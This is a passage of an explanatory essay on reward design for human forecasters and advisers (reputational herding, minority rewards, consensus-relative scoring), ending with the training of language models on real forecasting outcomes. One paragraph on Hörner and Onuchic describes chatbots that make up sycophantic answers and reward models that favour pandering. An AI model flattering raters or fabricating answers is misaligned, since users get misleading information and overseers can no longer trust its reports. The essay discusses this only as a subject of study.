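A forecaster with such a contract may therefore still care about his reputation. Suppose he loses one unit per squared point of difference between the signal the market infers and the outcome, and nine units per squared point of error in his forecast. If the market starts by expecting honesty and adjusts as before, the weight he puts on his signal settles at one third instead of falling to zero. When his signal is 4%, he forecasts 2.67%. The market expects this and can still work out his signal, but the forecast misleads anyone who takes it at face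 value. If accuracy has less than eight times the weight of reputation, the bonus can't stop the weight on his signal from falling to zero. With any larger weight on accuracy, he still shades his forecast somewhat.

Ottaviani and Sørensen's *Reputational cheap talk* describes another option, in which the employer pays the forecaster for the damage that honesty does to his reputation. In the growth example without an accuracy bonus, this payment would be twice the squared distance between the forecast and the prior. In the same units as before, a forecaster with a signal of 4% would expect a net payoff of 0.5 from saying 3% and of zero from saying either 2.5% or 3.5%. He gets the payment whether or not he turns out to be right, so it rewards him for disagreeing with the prior. It works only because it exactly matches the reputational penalty, and if he didn't care about his reputation, he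 would make the most extreme forecast he could.

A bonus for successful advice needs similar care. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025) studies an expert who recommends a safe or a risky option and whose judgement is tested only when someone tries the risky one. Suppose the gain in reputation from a visible success is worth 10 to her, and the loss from a visible failure is worth 30. She recommends the risky option only if she thinks it at least 75% likely to succeed. If those stakes stay the same, a bonus of 20 for success lowers the threshold to 50%, and a bonus of 60 lowers it to 30%. An employer who misjudges the stakes could easily set the bonus too high and make a timid adviser reckless.

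### Advisers who know how good they are

So far, the forecaster has known no more about his own talent than the market does. If he knows his own talent, he may have a reason to exaggerate, because well-informed people's honest opinions stray further from the conventional view. A forecaster whose signal is nine times as precise as the prior honestly forecasts growth at least one point away from 2% about 29% of the time. One whose signal is only a ninth as precise as the prior does so less than 0.2% of the time. A bold forecast is therefore evidence of talent even before anyone knows the outcome, so weak forecasters may make bold forecasts too, as the weaker managers did in antiherding.

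Trueman (1994) first analysed forecasters with this kind of knowledge, and Prendergast and Stole (1996) isolated the tendency to exaggerate in a model where the market never sees the outcome. Levy (2004) also found that people who care about their reputation may move away from the common prior. When the market does see the outcome, exaggeration is riskier, and which way experts distort their forecasts depends on what the market expects those forecasts to be. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's examples, experts exaggerate if the market expects honest best estimates. If it expects raw signals, they still lean towards the prior, though the abler ones lean less.

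This makes the bias hard to correct from outside. A client who knows that her adviser shades his forecasts toward the prior could move them back away from it, but the same correction would make an exaggerator's forecasts worse. Age is an uncertain guide to which bias an adviser has. Avery and Chevalier (1999) suggested that young managers, who know little about their own ability, would be conservative and that older ones would exaggerate. Prendergast and Stole predict the opposite for a manager who makes a series of visible decisions about the same unchanging question. A rule that scores only the size of the error avoids this problem, because every forecaster, good or bad, then does best by reporting his best estimate.

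### What happens to bold analysts

Stockbrokers' analysts are a natural test because they forecast earnings that companies later announce. *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) compared analysts' forecasts with what happened to their jobs. Inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts, and also over forecasts far from the consensus, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Inexperienced analysts also strayed less from the consensus than experienced ones.

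The growth model predicts a penalty for boldness even after controlling for accuracy. With *t* = *n*, the error in the inferred signal equals the forecast's own error plus the forecast's distance from the prior. If two honest forecasters miss by the same amount, the bolder one will therefore look less talented on average. The penalty could fall mainly on newcomers because, as in Holmström's model, a long record makes each new result less important. But a boss who dislikes dissent would also dismiss bold analysts, so the finding is consistent with both explanations.

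That newcomers stay closer to the consensus is weaker evidence of shading, because if they have poorer information, their honest forecasts should be closer too. In *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, Clement and Tse (2005) found that boldness rises with an analyst's experience and past accuracy. Career concerns could explain both patterns, but so could differences in skill among honest forecasters.

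Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, found that accurate analysts were more likely to move up to high-status firms, but so were analysts who were more optimistic than the consensus, after controlling for accuracy. Accuracy mattered less and optimism mattered more when analysts covered shares that their own firm had underwritten (helped a company to sell). The firm could check every forecast against the announced earnings, but it also had a commercial interest in good news.

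Shading, unlike honest caution, makes forecasters' errors predictable from their forecasts. If forecasters shade, growth will on average turn out higher than their high forecasts and lower than their low ones. If they exaggerate, the opposite happens. Even honest forecasts vary less than outcomes, so low variation alone doesn't show herding, although commentators often take it that way. In the growth example, the standard deviation of honest forecasts is 0.71 points, against 1 point for growth.

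By this test, analysts seem to exaggerate. Keane and Runkle warned that errors shared by all analysts make such tests less powerful than people usually assume. Later work by Zitzewitz and by Bernhardt and Kutsoati allows for these errors and for public information, and Ottaviani and Sørensen conclude that it clearly points to exaggeration in earnings forecasts. The simple reputational model can't explain this result, but a model in which analysts know their own ability could, and so could a contest in which only the closest forecast wins. Newcomers may still shade their forecasts toward the consensus while analysts as a whole exaggerate, so the evidence on dismissals doesn't contradict the evidence on forecast errors.

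### A laboratory test with coloured balls

Data on real analysts don't show what each one privately knew. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, solved this problem by supplying the signals. Each signal was a ball with a coloured shell, which the reporter could see, and a coloured core, which she couldn't see and which stood for the truth. The ball was equally likely to come from either of two urns. In the informative urn, the shell always matched the core. In the other, the shell's colour was unrelated to the core's.

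The reporter told an evaluator the colour of the shell. She had to report a blue shell truthfully but could call an orange one blue. The evaluator then saw the core and estimated the chance that the ball came from the informative urn. The reporter earned more when this estimate was higher, and the evaluator earned more for accurate estimates.

In one version, six of the ten balls in each urn had a blue core. A reporter who saw an orange shell should have put the chance of an orange core at 67%, so if the evaluator trusted her, her best choice was to tell the truth. In the other version, eight of the ten balls had a blue core. An orange shell then made an orange core only 43% likely, so her better choice was to say "blue".

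As the theory predicts, reporters lied more often when there were eight blue cores than when there were six. But they also lied frequently when there were six, even though honesty could have been an equilibrium. In experiments where advisers have a stake in the listener's decision, people usually reveal more than theory predicts. Meloso and colleagues found that advisers who cared about seeming well informed revealed less than theory predicts.

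The evaluators also had trouble working out what reporters were doing. They should have given less credit for a correct "blue" when many reporters said "blue" regardless, but they reacted more strongly to accuracy in the version with more lying. This gave reporters in that version somewhat more reason to be honest, but not enough. When computers that always believed the report replaced the human evaluators, reporters in the version with six blue cores learned to tell the truth. Computers that started without a view and learned from the reporters' behaviour didn't have this effect.

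A computer that treats every report as honest in effect applies a fixed accuracy rule. It sets the chance of an informative urn at two thirds when the report matches the core and at zero when it doesn't. The honesty it produced therefore supports Ottaviani and Sørensen's remedy. In Bocconi University's *Why pundits can be unreliable*, Nunnari similarly concludes that evaluators should judge experts by how accurate their advice proved to be. Ottaviani adds that firms should trust experts more when the question is more uncertain, which is consistent with the difference between the two versions.

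But the same rule would still lose information when there are eight blue cores. "Blue" is then the likelier core after either shell, so a reporter who wants to match the core always says "blue". This happens because she can only name a colour. If she could state a probability instead, and were paid according to a proper scoring rule, she would give blue a 57% chance after an orange shell and a 92% chance after a blue one, and her listener would learn which shell she had seen.

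### When the judge has to choose between two advisers

In all these models, the adviser's payoff rises smoothly with the market's opinion of him. The payoff is not smooth when an employer has to hire one of two candidates, and Hörner and Onuchic (2026) show in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* that this can restore honesty without any verified outcome.

Their judge faces an expert, who knows the true answer, and a quack, who knows nothing. The advisers know which of them is the expert, but she doesn't. The truth is equally likely to be anywhere on a scale from −1 to 1. Both advisers name a number at the same time, and each wants her to choose him. She has a private estimate that is at most some distance *e* from the truth, so any answer further than *e* from her estimate must be wrong and must come from the quack.

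If only one answer survives this check, she chooses the adviser who gave it. Suppose the expert tells the truth and the quack picks numbers at random from the whole scale. If both answers survive, she has no reason to prefer either adviser. But if she then tosses a coin, the quack will stop picking at random and pander in the usual way to what she is likely to believe, favouring moderate answers because they are more likely to survive. With *e* = 1/2, an answer of 0 survives half the time and an answer of 1 only a quarter of the time.

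The judge can remove the quack's incentive to be moderate by favouring the more extreme of two surviving answers. In the equilibrium with *e* = 1/2, a quack who says 0 wins about 42% of the time when his answer survives, and one who says 1 wins about 83% of the time. After accounting for the chance that each answer survives, his overall chance of winning is 21% either way, so he gains nothing by being moderate. The expert does best to tell the truth, because the true answer always survives and a false one can only lower his chance of being chosen. The judge picks the expert 79% of the time. Hörner and Onuchic prove that she could not do better with a longer debate or with any set of rules announced in advance.

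The judge in this scheme rewards extreme answers, yet nobody exaggerates, because her preference only makes up for the smaller chance that such an answer survives. She loses nothing by favoring extreme answers, since she does so only when she has no other basis for choosing. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, the market can't favor one of two equally credible forecasters, because they have the same reputation and therefore the same payoff. Hörner and Onuchic suggest that the older model fits people who value esteem for its own sake, and that theirs fits cases where reputation matters because someone will later choose whom to hire or follow.

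This is a good answer to the claim that reputation always produces herding, but it depends on how the judge breaks ties. She has to favour extreme answers by the right amount, and she has no incentive to do so because she is indifferent when both advisers survive. Other equilibria exist, including one in which both advisers give uninformative answers and she chooses at random. The basic model also assumes exactly one expert and one quack. If the expert is merely better informed than his competitor, he still tells the truth in the judge's best equilibrium, but the less informed adviser may lean towards moderate answers.

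Hörner and Onuchic apply the model mainly to people who compare answers from two chatbots, one with access to the relevant information and one that makes up its answers. In the basic model, the made-up answers have the same distribution as true ones, and in some extensions they are safer and more sycophantic. This setup fits a side-by-side test of two different products better than ordinary RLHF, where both answers often come from the same language model. The raters would also have to favour the less expected of two plausible answers. If they prefer the one closer to their own opinion, as the reward models in Shapira and colleagues' tests did on a sizeable minority of prompts, pandering will be rewarded even when they compare two answers.

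## Extra reward for being right when the majority is wrong

An accuracy bonus pays an analyst the same for correctly confirming the common view as for correctly rejecting it, but his boss may value the two very differently. If nine analysts have already told her that a plant will stay within budget, a tenth who correctly agrees changes nothing, while one who correctly warns of an overrun could save her millions. It seems natural to pay more for the warning.

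There are at least four ways to do so, and they have different effects. Suppose nine analysts each give the plant an 80% chance of staying within budget and the tenth says 60%. The boss could pay the tenth analyst for:

- *disagreement*, according to the gap between his probability and theirs, whatever happens to the plant;
- *correct disagreement*, with a fixed sum if he was on the right side of 50% and most of his peers were on the wrong side (a *minority reward*);
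- *accuracy beyond the consensus*, according to how far his Brier score beats the score of the other nine's average (a *consensus-relative score*);
- *improvement of the group's answer*, according to how much his report improves the Brier score of the whole group's average.

| Reward for | Plant stays within budget | Plant goes over |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Correct disagreement | 0 | 0 |
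| Accuracy beyond the consensus | −0.12 | 0.28 |
| Improving the group's average | −0.008 | 0.032 |

The minority reward gives him nothing even if the plant goes over budget, because his 60% forecast was on the same side as everyone else's. Rewarding disagreement alone is easy to reject, since an analyst who had done no work could collect the maximum of 0.80 by saying 0%. The other three schemes need more careful analysis.

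### Getting a crowd to look in different places

The main argument for minority rewards comes from Mann and Helbing's *Optimal incentives for collective intelligence* (2017). They worried about groups in which everyone consults the same source.

In their model, the answer to a yes-or-no question depends on many independent factors, each equally likely to point either way. Write *x*ᵢ for the direction of factor *i* (+1 or −1) and *β*ᵢ for its weight. The true answer is:

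*Y* = sign(*β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + … + *β*ₙ*x*ₙ)

Each member of a large group can look at only one factor, and votes the way it points. If *ρ*ᵢ is the share of the group looking at factor *i*, the group's answer is:

*Ŷ* = sign(*ρ*₁*x*₁ + *ρ*₂*x*₂ + … + *ρ*ₙ*x*ₙ)

When the shares are proportional to the weights, the two sums always have the same sign and the group is always right. But members choose their factor by what it pays, and those who earn less copy those who earn more. Mann and Helbing compared three rewards for a correct vote, where *z* is the share of the group that voted correctly:

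- the binary reward is 1, however many others were right;
- the market reward is 1/*z*, as if everyone who was right split a fixed pot;
- the minority reward is 1 if *z* is below one half, and otherwise 0.

Suppose, for example, that four factors determine the answer, the first with a weight of 2 and the others with a weight of 1 each. The first factor decides the answer unless all three others oppose it, which happens one time in eight. An adviser who watches only that factor is therefore right 87.5% of the time, compared with 62.5% for one who watches any other factor. Under binary rewards, every adviser ends up watching the first factor, so the group is no more accurate than any one of its members.

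Market rewards draw some people away from the first factor, because a correct vote earns more when fewer others share the reward. The shift stops when about 72% of the group is watching the first factor. That is still a majority, so the first factor decides every vote and the group remains right only 87.5% of the time.

Under minority rewards, people who watch the first factor earn nothing as long as they are the majority, because whenever they are right, most of the group is right too. People who watch the other factors earn the reward one time in eight, when the three small factors together outweigh the first. Members therefore switch away from the first factor until less than half the group watches it. The group is then always right if the rest are spread evenly over the other three.

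Mann and Helbing ran simulations with 3 to 10,000 factors and randomly drawn weights. The table compares their results for 10,000 factors with the four-factor case. The 51% is calculated from their formula for a group that watches only the most important factor. For the 81%, a coin toss is assumed to settle tied votes.

| Reward | What people watch when there are 10,000 factors | Group accuracy, 4 factors | Group accuracy, 10,000 factors |
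|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Almost all watch the most important factor | 87.5% | About 51% |
| Market | The top 10% of factors, in proportion to importance | 87.5% | About 65% |
| None, with attention spread evenly | Every factor equally | 81% | About 80% |
| Minority | Every factor, in proportion to importance | 100% | Close to 100% |

The choice of reward matters much less on simple problems. With fewer than ten factors, all three rewards kept the group's average accuracy above 90%, because one or two factors already predicted most of the answer. On larger problems, market rewards did worse than spreading attention evenly. Mann and Helbing suspect that stock and prediction markets also neglect many weak sources of information that would be powerful together. The comparison is a stretch, because their market has no price, and their agents can't see what others already believe or bet more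 when they are confident, as real traders can.

Within the model, the result is fairly robust. The group reached the same distribution of attention whether it started out evenly spread or with half its members on the most important factor. Mann and Helbing also show that the ideal distribution remains a resting point when the factors are correlated, although they could prove only for certain kinds of disturbance that the group returns to it. Minority rewards beat the other two reward schemes in finite groups with up to ten times as many factors as people. But the group was always less accurate when people were rewarded for votes shared by fewer than 40% or fewer than 60% of the group, instead of fewer than half.

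The group becomes more accurate even though its average member becomes less accurate. In the four-factor case, members are right 87.5% of the time when they all watch the first factor. When they divide their attention in proportion to the weights, the average member is right only 72.5% of the time, although the group is always right. Mann (2022), in *Optimising collective accuracy among rational individuals in sequential decision-making with competition*, similarly finds that when people decide one after another, competitive rewards can make the majority more accurate while more individuals get the answer wrong. A boss who counts votes may accept this, but a boss with a single adviser should want him to watch the first factor.

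Minority rewards also stop once they have made the majority always right, because they go only to people who are right when the majority is wrong. Mann and Helbing expect people to move on to unsolved problems at that point. But in their model, looking at a factor takes no work. If it took a month, analysts would need to expect some pay, and a pure minority reward would pay them only if the group kept making mistakes.

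### An adviser who can choose what to say

In Mann and Helbing's model, people choose which factor to look at, then always vote the way it indicates. The result is therefore about gathering information, not reporting it honestly. An adviser who wants a bonus can also choose what to report.

Suppose an adviser can see the majority's answer and gets 1 for agreeing with it correctly and 1 + *b* for dissenting correctly. A wrong answer earns nothing. If he gives the majority a probability *p* of being right, agreement has an expected value of *p* and dissent has an expected value of (1 − *p*)(1 + *b*). He does better to dissent whenever:

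*p* < (1 + *b*) / (2 + *b*)

With no bonus, the threshold is 1/2, and the adviser reports what he thinks is more likely. With *b* = 1, correct dissent earns twice as much as correct agreement, and the threshold is 2/3. An adviser who thinks the majority is 60% likely to be right then expects 0.6 for agreeing and 0.8 for dissenting, so he tells his boss that the majority is wrong even though he believes it is probably right. With *b* = 3, the threshold is 4/5. A pure minority reward gives nothing for correct agreement, so he dissents unless he is certain that the majority is right.

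Hiding the majority's answer from the adviser helps in some cases. For example, if the prior odds are even and the adviser and nine honest peers each have an independent signal that is right 70% of the time, the peers' majority is wrong about 10% of the time. Under a pure minority reward, the adviser wins only if he is right and the majority is wrong. The chance of this is about 7% if he reports his signal and 3% if he reports the opposite, so he reports honestly. But when the prior is lopsided, he can guess the majority's answer without seeing it. If the prior favours "yes" by 70% to 30% and signals are right only 60% of the time, every honest peer will say "yes" whatever their signal. He can then win only by saying "no", even when his own signal also points to "yes". A boss would most want a reliable dissenter on such questions, because conventional opinion is strongest there.

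The bonus is easier to defend when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If missing a real problem is twice as bad for the boss as investigating a false alarm, she should want a warning whenever the majority is less than two thirds likely to be right, and *b* = 1 leads the adviser to warn her in exactly those cases. She then has to read "the majority is wrong" as "this is worth checking". She would learn more from a stated probability, and she could apply her own threshold to it.

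The boss could also use the bonus to offset the damage that dissent does to an adviser's reputation. In the symmetric herding example, where A had an even chance of being right, following his own signal instead of copying A lowered manager B's expected reputation by about 22 points. A bonus for correct dissent that B valued as much as 45 points of reputation would offset that loss. But the boss would have to know how much B cares about his reputation, because the same bonus would push an adviser with no such concern to dissent even when he thought the majority was probably right.

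### Prizes for the closest forecast

A prize for the most accurate forecaster also rewards correct disagreement, even if its organisers don't intend it to. Only a few forecasters will be near the truth when it lies far from the conventional view, so each of them has less competition for the prize.

Ottaviani and Sørensen analysed this in a contest with very many forecasters, in which the closest one takes the prize. The forecasters have the same kind of information as in the growth example, where the prior mean was 2%, the signal 4% and the honest forecast 3.0%. Each forecaster weighs the chance that a number will prove exactly right against how many rivals would share the prize if it did. A small move from his honest forecast hardly changes his chance of being exactly right, but moving further from 2% reduces the number of rivals who would share the prize, so he gains by exaggerating.

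If all the others were honest, he would do best to ignore the prior completely and forecast 4%. As others exaggerate too, they spread out and leave less to gain from standing apart. In the only symmetric equilibrium where forecasts are weighted averages of the signal and the prior mean, the weight on the signal is:

*C* = (√(*t*² + 4*nt*) − *t*) / (2*n*)

As before, *t* is the precision of the signal and *n* is the precision of the prior. When both equal 1, the weight is 0.618 instead of the 0.5 used in an honest forecast, and he forecasts 3.24%. Compared with forecasting 3.0%, his chance of being exactly right is about 5% lower, but he would share the prize with about 10% fewer rivals.

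This does little harm if clients understand it, because they can still work out each forecaster's signal, which they couldn't do when forecasters were protecting their reputations. Even for a client who takes one forecast at face value, the average squared error rises only from 0.50 to 0.53.

Exaggeration can even help someone who averages many forecasts. Bazazi, von Zimmermann and colleagues (2019), in *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity*, cite theoretical work showing that competition for prizes makes people give less weight to what everybody knows, which makes the crowd more accurate. In the growth example, every honest forecaster leans towards the prior, so their average does too, although a large crowd's signals would together reveal growth exactly. If growth is 3%, honest forecasts average 2.5% and contest forecasts average 2.62%. The contest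 reduces the average's expected squared error from 0.25 to 0.15. But a client who knew how much weight honest forecasters put on the prior could remove the error entirely by doubling their average's distance from 2%.

Prizes are hard to get rid of because prestige can act as one. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) points out that, if forecasters can publicise their results, the prestige of finishing in the top few may tempt them to distort their forecasts even when their pay gives them no reason to. It suggests keeping the winners' names secret, but the platform might then have to pay more.

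### Scoring against the consensus

A consensus-relative score can reward correct disagreement without encouraging it for its own sake. Write *c* for the consensus probability, *r* for the adviser's report and *y* for the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). The adviser's score is the consensus's Brier score minus his own:

score = (*c* − *y*)² − (*r* − *y*)²

If he believes that the event has probability *q*, his expected Brier score is (*r* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), and he expects the consensus to score (*c* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The last term is the same in both, so it cancels:

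expected score = (*c* − *q*)² − (*r* − *q*)²

The adviser can't change the first part, but he can make the second part zero by reporting *r* = *q*. Honesty is therefore optimal, and his expected reward is (*c* − *q*)², the square of the gap between his belief and the consensus. If the consensus is 80% and he believes 60%, he can expect 0.04 by reporting 60%. If he exaggerates and says 40%, or repeats the consensus, he can expect zero.

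This derivation assumes that nothing he does affects *c*, which is false if *c* is an average that includes his own report. If his report has weight *w* and the others' average is *a*, his best report is *q* + [*w* / (1 + *w*)](*a* − *q*). He leans slightly towards the others to avoid improving the benchmark he is trying to beat. With ten equally weighted advisers he would say 61.8% instead of 60%, and with only two he would say 66.7%. The boss can prevent this by leaving each adviser's own report out of the consensus she compares him with.

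She will find it harder to stop him from influencing his colleagues. If he shows them his evidence and they come down from 80% to 70%, his expected score falls from 0.04 to 0.01. If he misleads them into saying 90%, it rises to 0.09. Someone whose advice everybody adopts would earn nothing, even if he had been the only one to see the problem. The consensus should therefore be calculated from reports his colleagues submitted before talking to him. Those reports also shouldn't be much older than his own, or he could beat the consensus just by reading the morning's news.

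With *c* out of the adviser's control, the consensus-relative score differs from an ordinary Brier score only by an amount he can't affect, so on any given question both scores give him the same reasons to be honest and to work. But if he can choose his questions and the boss pays more for a lower Brier score, the adviser will prefer easy questions with nearly certain answers. Under a consensus-relative score, those questions earn him almost nothing, so he will look for questions on which the consensus seems wrong.

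The score also doesn't by itself solve the problem Mann and Helbing started from, that everyone studies the same source. Suppose a plant's cost depends on steel prices, which account for four units of variance, and on ground conditions, which account for one. All the other analysts have studied steel. An analyst who can't see their forecasts will study steel too, because that leaves him with one unit of uncertainty instead of four. Subtracting the consensus's score doesn't change this comparison. But if he can read their forecasts before he starts, he already knows what steel prices imply, and studying the ground removes his remaining uncertainty. An ordinary accuracy score then gives him a reason to study the neglected source without any bonus for dissent, as long as the forecasts he can see show what his colleagues know.

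A group's average consensus-relative score can't be positive, because the Brier score of the average forecast is never worse than the average of the individual Brier scores. Poorly informed advisers should expect negative scores, and may refuse to answer unless the boss also pays a fixed fee.

### Paying for a better group answer

A boss who relies on the average of ten reports might prefer to pay each analyst for how much he improves it, but this can reward exaggeration. In the opening example, the analyst who believes 60% would lower the average from 80% to 78% by reporting that. He thinks the average should be 60%, so he reports 0% instead, which lowers it to 72% and raises his expected reward from 0.008 to 0.026. If the boss instead asks the analysts in turn and replaces the group's answer with each new report, improving the answer is the same as beating the consensus, and an analyst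 who reports only once does best by being honest.

Rewards for improving a group's answer can still work well when people learn by imitation instead of calculating what to report. Wang, Su and Plotkin (2026), in *An evolutionary origin of collective decision making in humans and machines*, describe such a reward, which they call feedback and which they and a colleague had introduced in 2025. Each agent looks at one factor and gives an opinion, a positive number for "yes" or a negative one for "no", with a larger number counting for more in the vote. The truth *Y* and the group's answer *Ŷ* are each +1 or −1, and the agent receives:

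payoff = opinion × (*Y* − *Ŷ*)

When the group is right, the bracket is zero and no agent gains or loses anything. If the group says "no" and the truth is "yes", the bracket is 2, so an agent with an opinion of +1 gains 2 and an agent with an opinion of −1 loses 2. Feedback is therefore similar to a minority reward, but it also penalizes agents for joining a wrong majority, and both the reward and the penalty are larger for stronger opinions.

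When agents under this rule imitate neighbours who earn higher rewards, the group eventually becomes almost perfectly accurate on any question that depends on a weighted sum of factors. If agents are rewarded for their own accuracy instead, they converge on the single most predictive factor, as they do under Mann and Helbing's binary reward.

No reward can make a simple vote work when the factors interact. For example, the answer might be "yes" when two factors are both high or both low, and "no" otherwise. Seeing only one factor doesn't help an observer predict the answer, and adding up the votes of people who have each seen one doesn't help either. Wang and colleagues show that a group can still learn to answer such questions by voting in layers, as when districts elect representatives who then vote.

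The reward also has to change. Ordinary feedback leaves a two-layer group at chance on these questions because it rewards agents whose own district had no effect on the result. Under what Wang and colleagues call marginal feedback, an agent receives the reward only when the vote in its district is close enough that its opinion, or a second copy of that opinion, would change the verdict. In simulations with about 10,000 agents in 101 districts, this produced 92–97% accuracy on four two-factor problems. Harder problems needed more layers. With six interacting factors, the best arrangement reached 57% with two layers, 87% with three and 90% with four.

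Unlike a minority reward, marginal feedback gives nothing to someone who is right against 99 colleagues in her district, because one more voice on her side would not have changed the outcome. Rewarding only people whose votes could have made a difference is sensible if the boss only counts votes. But if the boss also reads the reasons, the lone dissenter may be the person she most needs to hear from. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real institutions may misjudge who was pivotal. Their agents, like Mann and Helbing's, never plan what to say, whereas a calculating adviser who expected the group to be wrong would express the strongest opinion the rules allowed.

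Bazazi and colleagues tested rewards for individual accuracy and for group accuracy on 141 people in 23 groups. Participants marked places on a map of London, such as the area where most Korean residents live. They marked a first answer, saw the map again and then marked a final one. On some questions, the second map had a star at the average of the group's first answers. Participants earned entries in a prize draw either when their own final answer fell in the correct square of the map or when the group's average was accurate.

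When people earned entries individually, seeing the star moved their final answers closer to the group's first average and moved the group's final average further from the truth. Bazazi and colleagues put the probability of each effect at over 99%. When entries depended on the group's average, the probabilities were only 73% and 69%, which they regard as little evidence. They conclude that individual rewards encourage conformity and that group rewards preserve diversity.

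The evidence that the two kinds of pay have different effects is weaker than this suggests. A clear effect under one scheme and an unclear one under the other don't by themselves show that the schemes differ. Over all the questions, with and without the star, the probability that the schemes produced different group errors was only 65%. Conformity alone can't explain the larger errors either. If everyone moves halfway towards the group's average, the average stays where it was. For the average to get worse, some people must have moved more than others. The better informed may have given way too easily, for example, but the reported averages don't show whether they did.

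The individual reward in this experiment was also binary, with no extra pay for being right when others were wrong. The results offer some support for Mann and Helbing's view that ordinary accuracy pay makes people too similar, but they don't test minority rewards. Bazazi and colleagues object that the theory behind those rewards ignores social information, although people need to know what others think to tell which opinions are in the minority. Mann and Helbing called for experiments on how people respond to minority rewards, and Mann later recommended adjusting competitive rewards to each community by trial and error.

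Scoring people relative to the consensus discourages them from sharing what they know, but paying them as a group gives them a reason to share. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* proposes paying a selected group of forecasters according to the Brier score of their joint predictions, so that each gains when the others are better informed. However, if ten people split the bonus equally, each keeps only a tenth of what their own work adds to it.

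## Training AI systems on verified outcomes

Developers can score thousands of a model's answers against known results and measure how the model changes, so AI systems are well suited to testing outcome-based rewards.

### One step of training

Many developers use a method called *GRPO* (Group Relative Policy Optimization). One step goes as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question. They differ because it picks its words partly at random.
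2. A program scores each answer against the known result.
3. The program subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score. Standard GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's *advantage*.
4. The program adjusts the model to make answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. A cap limits how far one step can move the model.

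*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) gives the example of a hard problem that the model gets wrong 31 times and right once. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the right answer's advantage is about 5.6 and each wrong answer's is about −0.2. The training step therefore strongly reinforces the right answer, including the reasoning that led to it.

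A right-or-wrong reward works for maths problems, but it gives a model no reason to express doubt. Suppose the model's evidence suggests a 60% chance that a plant will go over budget. Answering "over budget" earns an average reward of 0.6, however confidently the model says it, and "I can't tell" earns nothing. If the model instead gives a probability and its reward is the negative Brier score, its best answer is 60%, as it would be for a human forecaster.

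To see how GRPO uses this reward, suppose an event is 70% likely on the available evidence, and the model's four sampled forecasts are 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The table shows each forecast's advantage when the program subtracts the average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Forecast | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Average, at 70% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.085 | +0.215 | +0.005 |
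| 70% | −0.015 | +0.085 | +0.015 |
| 80% | +0.035 | −0.065 | +0.005 |
| 90% | +0.065 | −0.235 | −0.025 |

The honest forecast, 70%, has the highest average advantage, but each training step uses only one outcome. The step reinforces 90% the most if the event happens and 60% the most if it doesn't. Training favours 70% only after many similar questions, when good and bad luck have largely cancelled out.

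Levy tested how much this luck matters, using school maths problems with answers between 25 and 75. Levy rewarded one small model for giving the right number. For a second, Levy replaced each answer with 0 or 100 by a weighted coin toss, so an answer of 70 had a 70% chance of becoming 100. A third was rewarded only for correct formatting. Levy ran the coin-toss version twice with different tosses. In one run, the model ended up closer to the one trained on the right numbers, and in the other, closer to the one trained only on formatting. Two runs are very few, but they suggest that luck can decide how much a model learns from a small set of real events.

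### Forecasting models trained on real events

Forecasting is the closest existing test of the proposed solution, because the reward depends on what happened and the model can state how sure it is. To avoid waiting for outcomes, developers use past events that the model hasn't seen.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on events. For each question, they picked a random date while betting was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model saw each question only once, because it started to memorise the results on a second pass. The best version also trained on 100,000 automatically generated questions and combined seven forecasts per question. This version used ReMax, a relative of GRPO that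 subtracts a learned baseline instead of the group's average.

| Forecaster | Brier score on 1,265 later questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Best trained version | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Calibration error measures the gap between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Training improved both measures, and the model beat o1, which is probably much larger, although averaging seven forecasts may account for some of that lead. The market was far more accurate than either model. The trained model's consensus-relative score, measured against the market's price, would be −0.039 per question.

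Even so, the model's forecasts seem to have contained some information that the market prices didn't. In a simulation where it bet one share on every question, buying "yes" when its forecast was above the market price and "no" when it was below, it made $52, compared with $39 for o1. Such a bet makes money if the forecast differs from the price in the right direction, even if it differs by far too much, whereas the Brier score penalizes the excess.

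In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) generated 5,120 training questions from news articles published before a cut-off date, without human question-writers. A second language model determined the outcomes from later news. They trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, using the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule. The trained model's Brier score improved by 27%, from 0.247 to 0.179, on 293 questions written by people for the forecasting site Metaculus. It also beat a model from the same family that had seven times as many parameters but lacked this training, which scored 0.211.

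The 27% is partly due to the low starting point. A forecaster who knows nothing and always says 50% scores 0.25, and the original model did hardly better. The comparison also leaves out human forecasters, so it doesn't show how close the trained model came to them.

In both projects, the researchers chose what the model would read. In *ALPHABET* (October 2026), Ye, Zhang and colleagues instead trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, to find its own evidence. The model could search and read a news archive that ended on the forecast date, and run calculations. They trained it on 1,028 Polymarket events, asking for forecasts on several dates before each event was settled. On 230 later events in the Forecast-Dojo benchmark, its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626. The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. Claude Sonnet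 4.6, on a high setting, scored 0.624.

These scores look much worse than the others because most of the questions had several possible answers, and this version of the Brier score sums the squared errors for all of them. It runs from 0 to 2, and spreading the probability evenly over the options would have scored 0.771. The crowd again scored better than the trained model, although training had closed almost half of the gap in logarithmic score.

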